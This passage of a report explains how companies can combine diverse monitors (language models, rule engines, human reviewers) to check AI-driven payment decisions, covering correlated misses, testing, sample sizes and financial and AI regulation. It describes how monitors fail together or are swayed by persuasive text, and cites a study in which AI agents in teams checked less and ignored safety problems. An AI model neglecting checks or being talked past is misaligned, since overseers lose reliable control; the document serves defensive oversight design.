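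Regulators also lack a reliable way to score diversity. The NRC warns against relying solely on a particular published scoring method, because nobody has benchmarked it. Ashmore and colleagues explain that DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, treats dissimilar programs as protection on top of other safeguards, because the benefit of dissimilarity usually can't be measured.

A long record without accidents cannot replace such a measurement. When a China Airlines A330 landed in Taipei on June 14, 2020, its three primary flight control computers failed almost simultaneously, disabling the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The pilots braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had been used on more than 8.7 million flights without this problem appearing.

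### Five ways in which monitors can differ

A company can make AI monitors differ in the records they read, the method they use, what they know of earlier reasoning, the family of model, and who runs them. Each difference guards against particular failures:

| What differs | What it guards against | Evidence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A false or incomplete record | Strong, but mainly from one payment task | Two records get their data from the same place |
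| Method: model, rule engine or person | Persuasive text, and mistakes common to language models | Good for rule engines, mixed for people | No rule covers the case, or the person reads only a summary |
| Reasoning context | One step's mistake influencing the next | Mixed | The model makes the same mistake again unprompted |
| Model family | Faults in one model, a bad update, or withdrawal | Weak for shared errors, good for withdrawal | All the models share a misconception |
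| Operator or data center | An outage, or an insider with access to one system | A few incidents | The systems run separately but make the same mistake |

In Zanolini's payment experiment, monitors that wrongly approved the same fraud had nearly always read the same record, whatever their model family. The best-supported requirement for payments is therefore that each monitor use a separate source. To check that two records are separate, the company has to trace each important field back to whoever first entered it and find out who can edit both records.

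Some decisions have only one source of evidence. If an employee claims that an expensive hotel was the only one available, there may be no record to confirm it. The company then has to find a new source, perhaps by asking the conference organizer, or accept that having several monitors read the same claim adds little.

A language model, a rule engine and a person are likely to find different cases difficult, which is the kind of diversity Littlewood and Miller's theory requires. Persuasive text has no effect on a rule engine, a language model may notice a duplicate bill that satisfies every rule, and a person can phone the supplier. Zanolini's panel of twelve language-model monitors failed its hardest test until it included a rule engine, which is direct evidence for mixing methods.

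The evidence on human monitors is less direct. In Kohli's study, human annotators' errors were much less alike than the models', but the annotators read the original questions. An approver who reads a model's summary misses whatever the summary omits, so they should not count as a separate method.

Rule engines are also getting cheaper. The Shape of Code notes that language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing programs, and that people are again experimenting with many implementations of one specification. But if the same model writes the rules and reviews the payments, it could misunderstand a policy the same way in both tasks, so someone who knows the policy should read the rules.

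Monitors differ in reasoning context when each one starts without the others' conclusions. Older software offers an encouraging parallel, since the same program can fail on one input and succeed on a slightly different one. Ammann and Knight reran programs from the 27-version experiment on slightly altered versions of cases the programs had failed. Littlewood and colleagues report that the chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. Tandem computers ran two loosely synchronized copies of the same software, and according to their records, this arrangement coped with 82% of software failures.

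The results for language models vary as widely. Fresh reviews by the same model found additional errors in Song's experiment, whereas reviews within the original conversation did more harm than good in ALERT-BENCH. The separate challenger and judge in AIDA reduced false alarms but not missed attacks. Hiding the earlier verdict takes almost no effort, so a company should do it by default. But it should not count the resulting review as a second source or method.

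**Model family.** The studies of shared errors give little reason to expect a model from a different family to make different mistakes. In the experiment by Gorbett and colleagues, mixing families lowered the correlation between errors but barely changed how often two models accepted the same false claim. A low correlation can also be misleading, because *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) found that disagreement among weak monitors is not useful diversity. A second family is still worth having as protection against a bad update or a sudden withdrawal. To catch more errors, a company should choose the second model by testing it on the cases that the first one misses.

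Running monitors under separate operators and in separate data centers protects against outages and against an insider who can change only one system. The monitors must also have separate administrators. This separation doesn't help if both systems accept the same false invoice.

One inexpensive monitor can combine these differences. A rule engine that reads the vendor record, runs inside the payment software and has its own administrator differs from the manufacturer's model in every row of the table, and it would have stopped the forged invoice. A second language model from another company, reading the same e-mail on the same platform, would have differed in only one row and might well have approved the invoice. A company that can afford only one change should usually add the rule engine, and choose a second model instead if no rule can describe the problem.

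### The price of a second monitor

Diversity reduces the overlap between monitors' false alarms as well as between their misses, so together they raise more false alarms. If either of two monitors can stop a payment and each wrongly stops 5% of good ones, together they wrongly stop 9.75% when their false alarms are independent (1 − 0.95²). A company with 2,000 good payments a month would have 195 of them to review, instead of 100 with one monitor. At 15 minutes each, the monthly review time rises from 25 hours to about 49.

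A fair comparison between one monitor and two should hold this workload constant. To keep the pair's false alarms near 5%, the company could relax each monitor until it wrongly stops only 2.5% of good payments. Each would then miss more problems. If each monitor's miss rate rose from 10% to 15%, and their misses had a correlation of 0.39, both would miss the same 7.2% of problems. That is better than the single monitor's 10%, but worse than the 4.5% the company would get by accepting the extra reviews.

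The company also has to decide what happens when monitors disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals, which turn red if the programs' results differ. Stopping a train is safe, but stopping a payment may incur a late fee, so the company needs someone with the time and authority to settle the disagreement. If nobody has time, staff will probably start approving disputed payments without checking them, making the second monitor useless.

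Monitors may also become less careful when they share the job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) examined why teams of AI agents can act less safely than one agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, with agents in teams checking less and more often ignoring problems or leaving them to others. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

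A modest loss of care can cancel most of the benefit of a second monitor. If each monitor misses 10% of problems alone but 30% when it knows another will check, and their misses are independent, the two together miss 9%, almost as many as one monitor working alone. The agents in the study worked as a team, so monitors that give separate verdicts may be less affected. A company can reduce the risk by not telling monitors about one another and by making each responsible for a specific question, such as whether the account number matches the vendor record. It can also test for this by running the same cases with and without a mention of other reviewers.

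### Counting joint misses

Testing starts with cases whose correct answers the company knows, such as past frauds and planted ones. Every monitor has to judge the same cases, and the company has to record each monitor's verdict as well as the panel's decision.

Suppose the manufacturer tests two monitors on 400 frauds. Monitor A misses 40, monitor B misses 32, and both miss the same 14. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 3 of the same frauds (40 × 32 / 400). Monitor B still catches 26 of the 40 frauds that A misses, so adding it would reduce the losses by about two-thirds. With 14 joint misses in 400, the 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate is about 2% to 6%.

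Sorting the cases by type shows where the problem lies:

| Type of fraud | Cases | Missed by A | Missed by B | Joint misses expected if independent within the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed bank account | 100 | 34 | 28 | 9.5 |
| All others | 300 | 6 | 4 | 0.1 |

Eckhardt and Lee's theory would predict most of the 14 joint misses from one difficult type of fraud. The manufacturer should therefore look for a better source of information on bank accounts before it pays for another general-purpose monitor.

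The mix of test cases also affects the measured joint failure rate. In the earlier example, half the cases were difficult, each check had a 20% chance of failing on those, and both checks failed on 2% of all cases. If only a tenth of the test cases were difficult, both checks would fail on 0.4%, and the company would underestimate its joint failure rate by a factor of five. The company should report results for each type of case and weight them by how often that type occurs. Since fraudsters can choose the type, it should also look at the type on which both checks fail most often.

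To choose a third monitor, the company should count how many of the 14 joint misses each candidate catches and how many false alarms it adds. A candidate that misses 20% of all frauds but catches 10 of the 14 is more useful than one that misses 5% and catches 2. If the company tries many candidates, one may look good by luck, so the winner needs a second test on new cases. A case that every candidate misses needs a different source or a person, because combining their verdicts cannot catch it.

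### Swapping models and withholding sources

Joint misses show that monitors fail together but not why. The company can find out by rerunning the missed cases and changing one thing at a time:

| Change | If the monitor now catches the fraud | If it still misses the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| A different model reads the same record | The first model was probably at fault | The record, the instructions or a shared misconception may be at fault |
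| The same model reads a different record | The first record was false or incomplete | The model or its instructions may be at fault |
| The same model no longer sees the requester's explanation | The explanation probably misled it | The cause lies elsewhere |

The company should repeat each rerun several times, because a language model can change its answer by chance. It should also include legitimate payments, since otherwise a monitor that has become stricter about everything will appear to have solved the problem.

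Withholding a source tests whether a monitor uses it. If the vendor record is missing, the monitor assigned to it should report that it can't check the account. If it approves the payment anyway, it is relying on something else, perhaps the invoice, and the company has fewer sources than it thought.

Falsifying a source can reveal which monitors depend on it, even indirectly. In a copy of its systems, the manufacturer could put a false account number in the vendor record and count the monitors that change their verdicts. Only those that read the vendor record should be affected. If the portal's monitor also starts to approve the fraud, the portal may be copying its data from the vendor record. The manufacturer should repeat this test for each source, and then for the summary, which may influence every human approver.

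The same approach works for access and outages. The company can list every account that can edit a monitor's instructions and check whether any account can edit more than one monitor's. It can also turn off its connection to one supplier and see which verdicts stop arriving.

Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that increase the possible harm, and combining several kinds of evidence because no single test of language models is fully reliable. The manufacturer could begin with simulated payments, then let the new monitors judge real ones without affecting them, and finally let them block a small share. At each stage, it should ask somebody to try to defeat the panel, because tests based on past frauds cover only methods that fraudsters have already tried.

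### How many cases are enough

Demonstrating a very low joint miss rate takes many cases. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a safety system must handle about 4,600 demands without a failure to give 99% confidence that it fails no more than once in 1,000, and about 46,000 for no more than once in 10,000. A company with 1,000 real frauds a year would need more than four years to accumulate 4,600 cases, even if it learned of every fraud. Planted cases are the only practical way to reach that number sooner, and they have to resemble real frauds.

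Changes to the system make this harder. Littlewood and colleagues describe a cautious approach, which is to treat a program as new after a fault is fixed and count only the tests it has passed since. The same approach applies to a new model version or an edited instruction. A company that updates its monitors every month will never collect 4,600 clean cases one at a time, so it needs a stored set that it can rerun after each update. It also has to replace some of these cases regularly, or it may adjust the monitors to pass the test.

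Most companies will not be able to prove that their panel misses fewer than one fraud in 1,000. They can still find large weaknesses by testing a few hundred cases, as the example with 14 joint misses shows. For rarer failures, they have to rely on a reasoned argument that the monitors don't share a cause of failure. The NRC's policy requires the same kind of argument for a diverse backup.

### What AI and financial rules require

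Laws on AI and finance deal with human oversight and dependence on suppliers, but they mostly leave the choice of monitors to the organization. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. It specifically mentions automation bias. These duties have been postponed until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

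High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and asylum decisions, so the manufacturer's invoice checks would probably fall outside these duties. The Act comes closest to requiring diverse monitors in its rules for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border uses. The Act does not require the two people to use different evidence.

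The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, addresses the loss of a supplier. Firms must assess whether they depend too heavily on one technology provider and must have exit plans for services that support critical functions. They may use several vendors, but DORA does not require it. Under British rules that took effect the same month, the Treasury can designate suppliers as critical to the financial system. Regulators can then require those suppliers to manage risks, test their resilience and report incidents, but these duties do not give each bank a second supplier.

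American guidance on bank models has focused more on errors. SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011, called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by informed people with enough independence to object and enough influence to get changes made. It also described comparing a model's results with those of alternative models or data. This comparison is close to the swapping test, but it is a way to validate a model, not a requirement to run two different monitors on every decision.

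In a November 2024 report on AI, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that advises governments and regulators, warned of risks to the whole financial system from firms depending on a few AI suppliers and from firms behaving alike because they use similar models and data. The board's reports do not bind banks, and they mainly address the risk of many firms failing together. A bank could use a different supplier from all its competitors and still have all its own approvers read the same model's summary.
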